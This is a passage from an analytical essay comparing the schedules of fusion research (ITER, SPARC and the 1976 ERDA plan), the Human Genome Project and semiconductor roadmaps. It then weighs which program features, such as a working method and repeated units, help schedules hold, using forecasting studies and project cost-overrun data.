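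The best-documented technical cause of delay is defects in the vacuum vessel, the steel ring in which the plasma will burn, and in its heat shield. The vessel comes in nine wedge-shaped sectors, and each sector, with its heat shield and two magnets, forms a module of about 1,100 tonnes. Workers lowered the first complete module into place in May 2022, according to ITER's slides for the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026). They had to lift it out in July 2023 because the edges to be welded had the wrong shape and the heat shield's cooling pipes had cracked. Taking the module apart took about six months, according to Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026), and the repair campaign lasted until 2026.

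The division of work among the members made such problems harder to avoid. Most members contribute parts rather than cash, and a single module can combine a vessel sector from Korea or Europe, heat-shield panels from Korea, and magnets from Europe or Japan (ITER Organization, 2025). Europe was to build seven of the nine vessel sectors, but Korea took over two of them in 2016. The last European sector reached the site only in autumn 2026. ITER Organization's *2023 ITER annual report* states that the new schedule depends critically on members delivering their parts on time and at the required quality. Managers have also been slow to get a clear view of progress. According to ITER Organization, the monitoring system that came with the 2024 schedule was more detailed than any they had before, and they added a dashboard of 21 performance indicators in 2026.

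ITER's longest delay was political and came before construction. Design work followed the meeting of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Dean writes that the partners could not agree to build during the 1990s, mostly for financial reasons, and the United States withdrew in 1998. In 2004 the remaining partners were still choosing between sites in Japan and France. Construction began in 2010, 25 years after the summit. The pandemic then delayed the project further, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the 2024 schedule was partly a response to it.

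Assembly has since run ahead of schedule. The first module under the new schedule went in three weeks early, in April 2025. The sixth followed on 28 July 2026 and the seventh on 25 and 26 November, by which time the work was about six months ahead. The seventh was the hardest to place so far because it had to fit between two neighbours with as little as 48 millimetres to spare. Even so, it took about 5.3 months from pre-assembly to installation, the shortest time yet, according to IT之家's *全球最大“人造太阳”第 7 个真空室模块吊装就位，安装进度超四分之三*. ITER expects to install the last two by the middle of 2027.

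ITER is ahead of a schedule that is two years old, which is little evidence about the promise made in 2006. Installation of its nine similar modules is going faster, and ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, credits the lessons from each lift. Because the task is repeated, it is the closest thing in fusion to the production stage of the genome project. Nobody will have had such practice when ITER burns its first tritium.

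ITER shows that a first-of-a-kind machine can be delayed even with a large budget. But it is weak evidence about the 1976 plan, which described a single national program under one agency. A country that built ITER alone could have avoided the negotiations over the site and the split production of parts, and perhaps saved ten years, but it would still have had to make the parts fit closely enough to weld. And since ITER has yet to make a plasma, its delays so far are not evidence about whether the physics would have worked as planned.

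### SPARC and other private schedules

Private companies avoid most of ITER's politics, and some now have a lot of money. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an MIT spinoff that is building a tokamak called SPARC in Devens, Massachusetts, is the closest to a result. By July 2026 it had raised $4 billion, about 30% of all the capital invested in fusion companies, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*.

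SPARC is much smaller than ITER because its magnets are stronger. They use high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance in stronger magnetic fields than older superconductors can tolerate. A stronger field can hold a denser plasma, which releases more power from the same volume. SPARC's design gain is above 10. According to Shankland, physicists who reviewed the early design thought it would pass breakeven if the company could make the magnets. The company tested a large prototype in 2021 and had tested 13 of the machine's main magnets by August 2026.

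When construction started in 2021, Commonwealth Fusion Systems planned to have SPARC running in 2025. In 2025, ENR reported that the machine was about 65% complete and could produce net energy as early as 2027. The company said it was about 75% complete in April 2026. At the end of July, its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said it was about 80% complete and declined to update the completion date, though Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises $1 billion* reports that he expects construction to finish in early to mid-2027. In August the company spoke of starting operations "in coming months". By October the start was due in 2027, according to UA.News' *CFS to receive $85 million for fusion energy chips*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

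If work continues at five percentage points in a little under four months, the remaining 20 would take about 15 months, until the autumn of 2027. This is only a rough check, because the percentages are rounded and the last stages of a project rarely go at the same speed as the earlier ones. Still, it suggests there is little slack in the current date. First plasma will come before breakeven, and Shankland describes a gradual climb to higher power in between.

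A slip of about two years is short for fusion, and other companies have missed their dates by more. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, lists several examples: Helion predicted scientific breakeven by 2017, Tri Alpha (now TAE) a commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020, and Lockheed, in 2014, a prototype within five years. Manheimer believes that all the private firms will fail and chose his examples accordingly, but the companies did miss these dates. Companies that need investors also have a reason to name early dates, and they seldom publish the funding or results on which those dates depend, so outsiders can't tell whether a date is a conditional schedule or marketing.

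Helion's contract to supply Microsoft calls for 50 megawatts in 2028. The German company Proxima Fusion aims for net energy in the early 2030s, according to UA.News' *Proxima aims to launch pilot fusion plant first*. *For a New Department of Energy lab to examine laser fusion* (2025) warns that the collapse of private efforts could also bring down government programs. If that is right, a missed date can lead to funding cuts, which the field can then blame for missing the next date.

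### The 1976 plan with the money paid

If Congress had fully funded ERDA's reference plan, managers would have assessed the tokamak in 1979, when few experimenters had seen confinement worsen under strong heating. They would probably have rated it well and started the next machine that year, to finish in 1985. Experimenters discovered H-mode in 1982, which would have been halfway through construction. By then engineers would have fixed the machine's size using the old, optimistic estimates of confinement, and quite possibly its shape too, as they did at Princeton.

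The program would then have had to rebuild the machine, or accept a lower gain and learn what it could. Either course would have taken time, and the plan had almost none to spare. ERDA's pessimistic date of 2005 is a better guess than 1998 at what full funding could have achieved, but even that date depends on the tritium blanket and the wall materials working at the first serious attempt.

Some of today's progress depends on high-temperature superconductors, which no amount of funding could have bought in 1976. Physicists discovered them only in 1986, in research unrelated to fusion. The 1976 plan did not need them, because a large tokamak like ITER can run on ordinary superconductors. But the small, relatively cheap machines that investors now favour do need them, so Congress could not have chosen to fund those machines in 1976.

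None of this shows that the money would have been wasted. With full funding, the United States would very likely have built a successor to the Princeton reactor by the early 1990s and started testing materials decades ago. Fusion scientists would now know whether a tokamak can ignite and whether a blanket can breed the reactor's fuel. They might have had a demonstration reactor by 2010 or 2020, or they might have learned that a tokamak makes a poor power plant. The record doesn't show which of these would have happened. It is strong evidence that full funding would not have met the 1998 target, but much weaker evidence against the claim that fusion would be further along.

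SPARC may soon provide a little evidence on this question. Like the cancelled Compact Ignition Tokamak, it is a small machine with a strong magnetic field, and it has the money it needs. If it passes breakeven within a year or so of its first plasma, Dean's belief that the earlier machine would have worked will look more reasonable, although SPARC's designers had about thirty more years of tokamak results. If it takes a decade, as the laser at Livermore did, the case that full funding would have met the 1998 target will be even weaker.

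## How much of the success depends on how completion was defined?

The scientists who announced that the human genome was finished had also defined "finished". The chip industry's committees wrote the roadmaps that the industry then beat, and they revised them every year. A sceptic could argue that neither program was any better at prediction than fusion, and that both just had easier ways to declare success. It is clear whether a fusion plant supplies electricity, but a laboratory can call a genome complete when 8% of it is missing, and a chipmaker can name a chip after a length that doesn't match any part of it. Judging both programs by stricter definitions than their own would test this objection.

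### What the 2003 genome left out

NHGRI reports that the Human Genome Project finished 99% of the gene-containing part of the genome, against a goal of 95%. The project also beat its accuracy standard of 99.99%, which allows one error per 10,000 bases. Checks published in 2004 found about one error per 100,000 bases.

The definition of completion covered only the "gene-containing part" of the genome. Most genes lie in loosely packed DNA called euchromatin. The project did not try to sequence the rest, called heterochromatin, which is tightly packed and consists mostly of repeated sequences. In 2004 the consortium estimated that, of the genome's 3.08 billion bases, its sequence lacked about 198 million in heterochromatin and another 28 million in gaps elsewhere. That is a little over 7% of the genome, and later estimates of the missing share run from 8% to nearly 10%.

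The missing stretches included the short arms of five chromosomes and the centromeres, the dense middle sections of the chromosomes. According to Rockefeller University's *The human genome is, at long last, complete*, the reference genome filled the centromeres with long runs of the letter N, for "unknown base". The part that the project covered also had errors, such as stretches that appeared twice by mistake.

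The reasons were technical. The project's machines read at most about 1,000 bases at a time. If a sequence repeats for much longer than that, readings from different places look identical, and the computer that joins them can't place each one correctly or count the copies. For some other stretches, the centres could not obtain a clone to read.

Filling these gaps required machines that could read much longer pieces of DNA and new software to assemble them. The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium released a nearly complete version in 2021. *A complete human genome sequence is close* (Reardon, 2021) reported that it added 200 million bases and 115 protein-coding genes, but the Y chromosome was still unfinished. The consortium formally published its complete sequence in 2022. If the promise to Congress had meant every base, the project would have been about 17 years late instead of two and a half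 years early.

### Did the goal change late?

Part of the standard was in place well before the end. The 1998 plan kept an existing accuracy rule and required the centres to record the size and position of any "irreducible gaps", so the planners already expected some gaps five years before they finished.

But that plan also promised the "complete" sequence, and its goals for 2003 didn't specify what percentage of the genome that meant, so the 95% figure must have come later. The Scientist's *The Long Road to Complete the Human Genome Project* reports that in 1999 the consortium's stated objective for 2003 was a final version with all gaps closed and errors corrected. So the leaders had allowed for gaps in advance, but they settled the percentage late and sometimes promised the public more than they expected to deliver.

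Eric Green, then the director of NHGRI, defended the 2003 announcement in Scientific American's *Completing the Human Genome Sequence (Again)*. He wrote that the project's leaders never intended to continue until they had read all three billion bases, and that they deliberately called the sequence "essentially complete" in their scientific paper. He attributed the bolder claims to "the champagne talking". Green is not a neutral source, because he ran the institute that declared the project finished, but the 1998 plan supports his account of the gaps left in the sequence.

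A more serious weakness is that the standard excused any gap that no available technique could close. A program can always meet a standard that excuses whatever it can't do. By the same reasoning, a fusion laboratory could define success as the highest energy gain its magnets allow. The genome standard was stricter only because it also set fixed minimums for coverage and accuracy, which outsiders could check. An independent group did this by resequencing a random sample of the finished clones, about 34 million bases in all.

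The working draft raises a similar suspicion. When Celera announced its plans in May 1998, the public project's scientists dismissed the likely result as a rough draft with many holes. *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*, in The Scientist, reported that a few months later the project's scientists announced a "working draft" of their own, due at about the same time as Celera's. The draft they published in 2001 lacked about a tenth of even the gene-containing part of the genome. But the project had added the draft as an extra milestone and kept a deadline for the finished sequence.

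Whether the narrower goal was good enough depends on what people wanted the sequence for. Most biologists wanted to find genes, and the sequence worked well for that. In 2004 the consortium looked for 17,458 known genes in the finished sequence and found 99.7% of them essentially whole. The 115 protein-coding genes added in 2021 are about half a percent of the human total. Scientists who study cell division lost more, because centromeres help control it. A person could not live without the missing DNA, according to Discover's *Scientists Have Finally Mapped the Entire Human Genome*.

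The missing part of the genome is also evidence about why schedules hold. In 1990 laboratories had a working method for reading ordinary DNA but no way to assemble long repeats. They finished the ordinary DNA early, and the repeats took until the 2020s. This comparison between two parts of the same genome fits the view that a working method decides the schedule. The comparison is imperfect because the project ended in 2003, and later work on the repeats probably never had as much money or as many people as the project did.

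### The sequence came before the medicine

In the 1998 plan, the project's sponsors also expected the sequence to help develop "highly accurate DNA-based medical diagnostics and therapeutics". The plan gave no date for these and no test of whether they had been achieved, so they were never milestones.

The medical uses of the human genome came more slowly than the sequence. Around 2003, researchers began to describe $1,000 per genome as the price at which sequencing would become practical in clinics. The price has since fallen more than a millionfold, according to Green. Yet in 2022 he wrote only that it "seems possible" that doctors will eventually identify every variant in a patient's DNA and use them all to guide treatment. Doctors were already using many genetic tests by then, but not in the comprehensive way he described.

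This makes the comparison with fusion less fair than it looks. ERDA set a date for the useful product itself, a plant that supplies electricity, whereas the genome planners set one for a research tool. If ERDA had promised only a tokamak that burned deuterium and tritium, it would have delivered one in 1993, though late. If NIH and DOE had set 2005 as the date for the kind of medicine Green described, they would have missed it by at least 17 years.

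### How fast chips were supposed to run

The chip industry looks best when people judge it by feature size. But customers bought chips for their performance, and for decades the most familiar measure of performance was clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. The table shows the clock speeds in gigahertz from three editions of the roadmap.

| Edition | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 | 2020 | 2022 |
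|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 11.5 | 19.3 | 28.8 | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2005 | 15.1 | 23.0 | 39.7 | 73.1 | Not covered |
| 2007 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 12.4 | 14.3 |

The 2001 figures come from slides by Kahng (2002), who worked on the roadmap's design chapter. The others are from ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005) and its *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007). Between 2001 and 2005 the committee raised its figure for 2016 by more than a third. In 2007 it cut the new figure by about three-quarters.

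The 2005 edition took its growth rate from individual transistors. The committee expected a transistor's switching time to fall by about 14.7% a year, which would make the transistor about 17.2% faster each year (1 ÷ 0.853 ≈ 1.172). It also assumed that a clock cycle would always last as long as a signal takes to pass through 12 simple switching stages, so the whole chip would speed up at the same rate.

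Processor speeds had risen at about this rate until then. *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors*, an Intel lecture (Young, 2005), gives 2.0 gigahertz for 2001 and 3.8 for 2005, which is 17% a year. But the roadmap's figure for 2005 was already 5.2 gigahertz, over a third higher. Definitions may explain part of that difference, since the roadmap's figure was the highest speed obtainable in local circuits.

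In 2007 the committee cut the growth rate to about 8% and started from 4.7 gigahertz. By 2011 it had cut the rate again, to about 4%, though it had also changed how it measured clock speed. Here is what each rate implies for 2022 if all three start from 4.7 gigahertz in 2007:

- At 17.2% a year, processors would run at about 51 gigahertz.
- At 8%, they would run at about 15. (The 2007 edition's own figure is slightly lower because its exact rate is a little under 8%.)
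- At 4%, they would run at about 8.5.

The fastest desktop processors sold in 2022 reached a little under 6 gigahertz, and only in short bursts. Clock speeds had risen by about 2.5% a year from Intel's 3.8 gigahertz in 2005. The rate used in the 2005 edition was almost nine times that, and even the 4% rate was too high.

### How heat ended the increase in clock speeds

The committee had been relying on a rule known as Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

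power ∝ *C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt), *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every length to 0.7 times its old value and lower the voltage by the same factor. The capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power is then 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half what it was. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip runs 40% faster and gives off no more heat than before.

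This works only if the voltage keeps falling. A switched-off transistor still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. By the mid-2000s they could not lower that voltage much further. If the operating voltage stays the same while transistors shrink and speed up, each transistor uses as much power as before, but twice as many fit in a given area, so the heat from that area doubles. Even if the clock speed stays the same, the heat still rises by about 40%.

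The roadmaps were slow to reflect this. In 2001 the committee expected high-performance processors to run on 0.5 volts in 2013. The 2005 edition moved the date to after 2018, and the 2007 edition moved it to after 2022. Between 2001 and 2007, the forecast date therefore slipped by at least nine years, which is no better than many fusion forecasts. The 2007 edition projected that the voltage would fall from 1.1 to 0.65 between 2007 and 2022, while the transistor's gate, which switches it on and off, would shrink from 25 nanometres to 4.5. Under Dennard scaling, the voltage would have fallen to about 0.2.

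ITRS explained in a footnote that it had lowered its projected growth in clock speed because recent increases had slowed and because designers had to keep a chip to about 200 watts, the most that was affordable. The 2001 edition had mentioned heat, but only as a reason not to divide the processor's work into ever shorter steps. The committee did not treat total power as a separate limit on clock speed until 2007, after the slowdown had become visible in products.

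The clock speed projections came from the same companies and planning process as the density milestones. Density kept increasing because engineers still had ways to shrink and rearrange the parts. Clock speed stalled, despite the published schedule, when the method for increasing it stopped working.

### Is a missed target better than a wrong forecast?

Defenders of the roadmaps can argue that it is unfair to judge the clock speeds as predictions, because the committee called its numbers targets. The 2007 edition warns that it would be a serious mistake to treat every number as "on the road to sure implementation".

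This defence has two problems. ITRS introduced the 2005 table of clock speeds as an attempt "to forecast" them, so the committee did not keep to the distinction between targets and predictions. Calling the numbers targets also changes only the kind of failure, from a bad prediction to a goal the industry didn't reach, and not the size of the gap. The defence would work better for numbers marked in red, which the committee said were only warnings.

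Someone studying the roadmaps later wrote to several people in the industry about the 2007 revisions, asking whether the earlier editions had failed to predict the slowdown or had kept ambitious targets until defeat became inevitable. Most of those who replied discussed the engineering. Only Dennard addressed the question, and he declined to choose. He said he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", and added that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

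His remark suggests why the committee might have published a number it doubted. A supplier that plans for faster progress than actually occurs wastes some of its research money, but it may lose its customers to a better-prepared rival if progress is faster than it planned for. When losing those customers would cost much more than the wasted research, planning for the faster pace can make sense even if the slower one is more likely. But a number chosen for that reason is a poor forecast, and it would have badly misled anyone outside the industry who used it as one.

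### When node names stopped being measurements

For years the name of a technology node was a real measurement, the smallest half-pitch on any product, but by 2007 no single length could represent the whole industry. That year's tables list a half-pitch of 65 nanometres for the main type of memory, 68 for processors and 54 for flash memory, and a gate length of 25 nanometres. The committee dropped the term "technology node" partly because it thought singling out one product would be misleading.

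Chipmakers kept the names for marketing. Each new name was still about 0.7 times the last, as in 10, 7 and 5 nanometres, although the lengths on a chip were no longer all shrinking together. Much of the extra density came from more efficient layouts and from transistors that stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. In the "3-nanometre" chips of 2022, the closest metal lines were about 24 nanometres apart, a half-pitch of 12.

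Judging the industry by these names means relying on the companies' own definition of success. The measured lengths are a better guide, and they are more favourable to the roadmap than one might expect. The 2007 edition was nearly right in scheduling a half-pitch of 11 nanometres for 2022. The 2005 edition scheduled about 72 million transistors per square millimetre for high-performance processors in 2020. Apple's M1, a laptop processor released that year, had 16 billion transistors on about 120 square millimetres, or roughly 130 million per square millimetre. The two figures are for different kinds of processor, but the difference is large enough to show that the industry's record on density does not depend on what it called its chips.

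### A test for revised goals

A program's managers may drop a requirement because they have learned that nobody needs it, or to hide that they can't meet it. To tell which, an outsider can score the program against the original goal, then check whether the people it was meant to serve lose anything without the requirement and whether the managers said openly what they dropped and why.

A revised definition of completion has to be judged against the purpose stated before the revision, since a program that may also rewrite its purpose can pass any test. If nobody loses anything when a requirement is dropped, the requirement was useless. If people do lose something, the program has failed, and it is hiding that failure unless it tells them.

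| Revision | Did users lose anything? | Did the program say so? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome project leaves out most repeated DNA | Little for finding genes, more for studying cell division | Yes in its papers, less clearly in public | Mostly harmless, but oversold |
| Genome project drops its goal of 600 trainees a year (1993) | Probably, since the field needed trained people | Yes, it called the goal "unattainable" | Admitted failure |
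| Fusion program drops its date for a demonstration plant (1996) | Yes | Yes | Admitted failure |
| Roadmap cuts the growth in clock speed (2007) | Yes, for some software | Yes, with the old rate, the new one and the reason | Admitted failure, but late |
| Roadmap stops using "technology node" (2007) | No, because the tables still gave the lengths | Yes | Useless requirement |
| Chipmakers keep node names that no longer match a length | Yes, buyers can't compare chips by name | Not in the names themselves | Hides slower shrinking |

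The clock-speed revision is the hardest to judge. The committee argued that better chip designs and software would now deliver the performance that faster clocks used to. ITRS's *Design* (2011) describes the design group as responsible for the roadmap's models of both clock frequency and power, so the group was well placed to judge how much power faster clocks would need. The argument was right for many uses, because a program that divides easily among several slower cores still runs faster. But some programs have to do one step after another and gain little from extra cores, so their users lost speed gains that the roadmap had led them to expect.

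The roadmap could have made such revisions easier to judge in advance. The committee admitted that it printed two kinds of numbers in red. It expected the industry to reach some of them eventually, perhaps late. It thought the industry would never reach the others, either because another solution would make them unnecessary or because progress would stop. Readers could not tell from the colour which requirements the committee already expected to abandon.

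## Which features separate schedules that held from schedules that slipped

The histories of the fusion program, the genome project and the chip industry suggest eight features that might separate the schedules that held from the one that slipped. Publishing a roadmap isn't one of them, since all three did. The scores below are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| Feature | Fusion (1976 plan) | Genome project (1990 plan) | Chips (1994 roadmap) |
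|---|---|---|---|
| A working method at the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agreed, measurable test of completion | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Work made of many repeated units | No | Yes | Yes |
| Short trials | No | Yes | Partly |
| Funding delivered as planned | No | Mostly | No plan, but the money came |
| Rewards for each intermediate step | No | Yes | Yes |
| Substitutes when one route fails | On paper | Partly | Yes |
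| A goal that stays fixed | Yes, until 1996 | Partly | No |
| *Did the schedule hold?* | *No* | *Yes* | *Yes, for density* |

The genome project gets a "yes" for its method because laboratories could already sequence DNA in 1990, though slowly and expensively. It gets only a "partly" for its test of completion because the sponsors decided late how much of the genome had to be finished. Fusion had the clearest test of the three, since a plant either supplies electricity or doesn't.

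Chips count as repeated work because each generation involved the same task of making circuits smaller, though each also needed some new tools. A generation took two or three years, which is long for a trial, but engineers could test changes on wafers in the meantime. The large tokamak that ERDA wanted to start in 1979 would have taken six years to build. The chip roadmaps came with no budget, and companies paid for the work out of growing sales.

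The magnetic mirror, fusion's main alternative to the tokamak, was never ready to replace it. Genome centres could take over one another's work and change their machines, but they all depended on Sanger's chemistry. Chipmakers already had working substitutes when extreme-ultraviolet lithography was late.

Two of the eight features, a measurable test and a fixed goal, do not explain why fusion's schedules slipped. Fusion did at least as well as the other programs on the first and better on the second. The chip committee changed its roadmap's dates almost every year, and the industry still beat those in the 1994 edition. Both features make it possible to judge a schedule, but these cases give little evidence that they help anyone keep it.

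Two features, steady funding and a stable goal, are also hard to judge in advance. When a program begins, an outsider can see the promised funding and the announced goal, but not whether either will last.

### Four machines in a row

ERDA's reference plan needed four large tokamaks in succession, from the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor to the demonstration reactor. Suppose each had an 80% chance of being on time, whatever happened to the others. The chance that all four were on time would be

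0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

So a program whose managers are right to feel confident about every step will still probably miss its final date. If the program also follows a second, independent route with the same odds, it misses the date only if both routes are late, a chance of 0.59 × 0.59, or about 35%. The second route raises the chance of meeting the date from 41% to 65%, but the program has to pay for up to eight machines instead of four.

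The 80% is only an illustration, and the assumption of independence matters more than the number. Machines on the same route share designers, budgets and theories. If a shared cause made all four either on time or late together, the route would have an 80% chance of being on time instead of 41%. But if that cause also affected the second route, the second route would add nothing. Assuming independence can therefore understate a long chain's chance of being on time and overstate the value of a backup.

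For fusion, the serious error was the second, assuming that the machines would succeed or fail independently. The tokamak and the mirror relied on different physics but shared an appropriation, and the budget cuts that slowed the tokamak ended the mirror program. Assuming independence also ignores learning, since a first machine that works well can improve the odds for the next, as long as the next isn't already half built.

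Dividing work among many groups helps keep a project on schedule when their output is interchangeable. The genome project needed a total number of bases, so a fast centre could make up for a slow one. If it had needed each of its twenty centres to finish on time, and each had an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance of all twenty succeeding would have been about 1%.

### What three famous cases cannot show

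An obvious objection to the table is that three programs are too few to show which of its eight features matter. If a feature has nothing to do with schedules, and a coin toss decides whether each program has it, it still has a one in eight chance of matching the outcomes perfectly, by being absent from fusion and present in genomics and semiconductors. With eight such features, the chance that at least one of them matches is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 66%.

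Six of the eight features match, at least roughly. That is more than luck would normally produce if the features were unrelated and were scored by someone who didn't know how the programs turned out, but neither condition holds. The features overlap, since work made of small repeated units nearly always has short trials too, and anyone who draws up such a list already knows that fusion was late. People also remember these programs because their results were extreme, and overlook ordinary programs that had all eight features and finished three years late.

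Comparisons within a single program are better evidence than comparisons between programs, because more of the circumstances stay the same. The contrasts between ordinary DNA and long repeats, and between chip density and clock speed, suggest that having a working method helps a schedule hold. The larger wafer that chipmakers never adopted suggests that rewards help too. But all three comparisons come from the same programs that suggested these features, so they are not independent tests.

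### How far ahead a price trend can see

Statistical studies of technology prices cover many more cases, and two rules dominate them. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, the price of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each rule to the data up to some past year, used it to forecast the later years, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best and Moore's law was close behind.

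The two rules perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If production doubles at a steady rate, a fixed fall in price per doubling is also a fixed fall per year. This makes the funding explanation hard to confirm, because buying more of a technology brings a price target forward only if production drives prices down, and not if prices simply fall with time. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), could not settle the question either. It found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and when one rule's forecast was too high or too low, the other's usually was too.

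Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such forecasts go wrong. In their model, the logarithm of a price changes each year by an average amount, *μ*, plus a random shock of typical size *K*. The forecaster estimates *μ* from the last *m* yearly changes and extends the trend *τ* years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of *K*², is

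(*m* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m*)

The *τ* term inside the brackets comes from the shocks, which accumulate from year to year. The *τ*² ÷ *m* term comes from a small error in the estimated trend, which grows with every year the forecaster extends the trend. The factor in front accounts for having to estimate *K* and matters only when there are few data.

With ten years of data, the formula gives about 1.4 for a forecast one year ahead and 25.7 for one ten years ahead. The typical error is *K* times the square root of these values, so it grows from 1.2*K* to 5.1*K*, a little over fourfold.

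Dividing the typical price error by the average yearly change gives a rough estimate of how many years off a roadmap's dates could be. The table shows the results for four technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates of *μ* and *K*.

| Technology | Average fall in price per year | Yearly shock (*K*) | Typical error in a ten-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 2.4 years |
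| Memory chips | 36% | 0.38 | 4.3 years |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 5.0 years |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 7.6 years |

The true errors are probably about 40% larger than the simple formula gives. Farmer and Lafond found that squared errors were roughly twice the formula's, because good and bad years tend to come in runs.

They also found that prices are harder to predict for technologies that improve faster. The date on which a price will reach a given level can still be easier to predict, because a bad year causes less delay when the price is falling quickly. The 1994 chip roadmap put the 130-nanometre generation ten years ahead and was wrong by about three years. The roadmap forecast feature size, not price, but a straight-line extrapolation from a decade of transistor prices should have been expected to miss by about as much. The committees forecast density well mainly because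 it was easy to forecast.

All these results come from technologies that had already succeeded to some extent. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of prices and production for each one, which excluded any technology not yet on sale. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose prices had not fallen significantly. One was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They mention that for several decades American forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three.

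Every technology in the price studies had a working method, so these studies can't test whether having one matters. They show how predictable progress can be once people are making and selling something. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* offers a little evidence about the earlier stage. It describes MIT Technology Review's picks of coming breakthroughs as poor forecasts, and links this to the magazine's likely emphasis on new science. It recommends watching components that have already improved for decades, such as integrated circuits.

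Forecasts for proven technologies can also be too cautious. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a comparison of expert judgements and statistical models for six energy technologies. Both tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

### Solar farms and nuclear plants

The best evidence on repeated units comes from construction. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the inflation-adjusted final costs of 11,011 projects in 126 countries with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. The table shows eight of its 23 project types.

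| Project type | Average cost overrun | Projects more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 39% | 27% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% |

They attribute the differences to modularity, the degree to which builders can assemble a project from standard parts that don't depend much on one another. A solar farm is the same cell repeated many times. Most nuclear plants and dams are designed for one site, so each has its own unexpected problems.

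To test this, Flyvbjerg and colleagues grouped solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines as "modular natives", projects built from modules from the start. These ran 12% over budget on average, compared with 54% for everything else. The difference is greatest among the worst cases. In their fitted curves, the chance of an overrun larger than *x* is proportional to 1 ÷ *x*^*α*, where *α* is 2.63 for the modular projects and 0.97 for the rest. Doubling *x* cuts the chance to about a sixth for modular projects but only to about half for the others. Because *α* is below 1 for the others, their curve has no finite average, so the average of their past overruns is a poor guide to the next one.

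The comparison is weaker than it looks. There is no accepted measure of modularity, so the researchers classified the four project types with the smallest overruns as modular natives, which guaranteed some difference between the groups. Pipelines, which ran 14% over budget, were classified as modular, but roads, at 15%, went into the other group. Information technology makes up about half of that other group, and without it the group's average overrun falls from 54% to 33%. The paper also analyses costs rather than completion dates, although projects that run far over budget are often late.

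Even so, the gap between solar farms and nuclear plants is too large to come from the grouping. It also helps separate the effect of having a working method from the effect of building in small, repeated units, two features that go together in the three main programs. Engineers have had a working method for nuclear power since the 1950s, yet more than half the nuclear projects ended at least 50% over budget. A working method is evidently not enough when every unit is a large, one-off job.

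Information technology projects count against the claim that short trials keep a program on course. A programmer can test a change in minutes, but these projects still ran 73% over budget on average. Perhaps many of them were tested as complete systems only near the end. If so, how soon a trial shows whether the whole system works matters more than the speed of the smaller trials before it.

### The American cancer program

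Four programs that were not used to choose the eight features provide a further test. The first is the campaign against cancer that followed the National Cancer Act of 1971. Its most optimistic supporters promised a cure by the American Bicentennial in 1976, according to the Cancer History Project's *A document in perspective*. An interviewer in the National Cancer Institute's *Hope and Promise Are Becoming More Real!* also recalls the goal as a cure within five years.

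In the 1980s the institute set a better-defined goal of halving projected cancer deaths by 2000. The plan, excerpted in the research newsletter The Cancer Letter, depended on "full, aggressive application of existing knowledge" about prevention, screening and treatment. This could be read as a claim that a working method already existed, and for some parts of the problem one did. People knew that smoking caused most lung cancer and that Pap smears caught cervical cancer early. But according to an outline of the plan by the ACCC, an association of cancer centres, full use of the best existing treatments was expected to cut deaths by only 10 to 15%, and advances then in sight by another 10%. The rest had to come from changes in the habits of millions of people and their doctors.

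Experts disagreed about the goal while there was still time to meet it. In 1989 Peter Greenwald, who had helped draft it, called it "reachable" but said it depended on a huge national effort, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘War on Cancer’ Strategy Challenged by Critics*. The statistician John Bailar said, "There is no hope whatever of obtaining that goal."

Bailar was right. Bailar and Gornik found in *Cancer Undefeated* (1997) that the age-adjusted death rate from cancer was 6% higher in 1994 than in 1970. The rate peaked in 1991 and then fell by less than 1% a year for the rest of the decade, according to *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem* in Issues in Science and Technology. The American Cancer Society later set a goal of halving the death rate between 1990 and 2015, and reported that the country got halfway to that goal.

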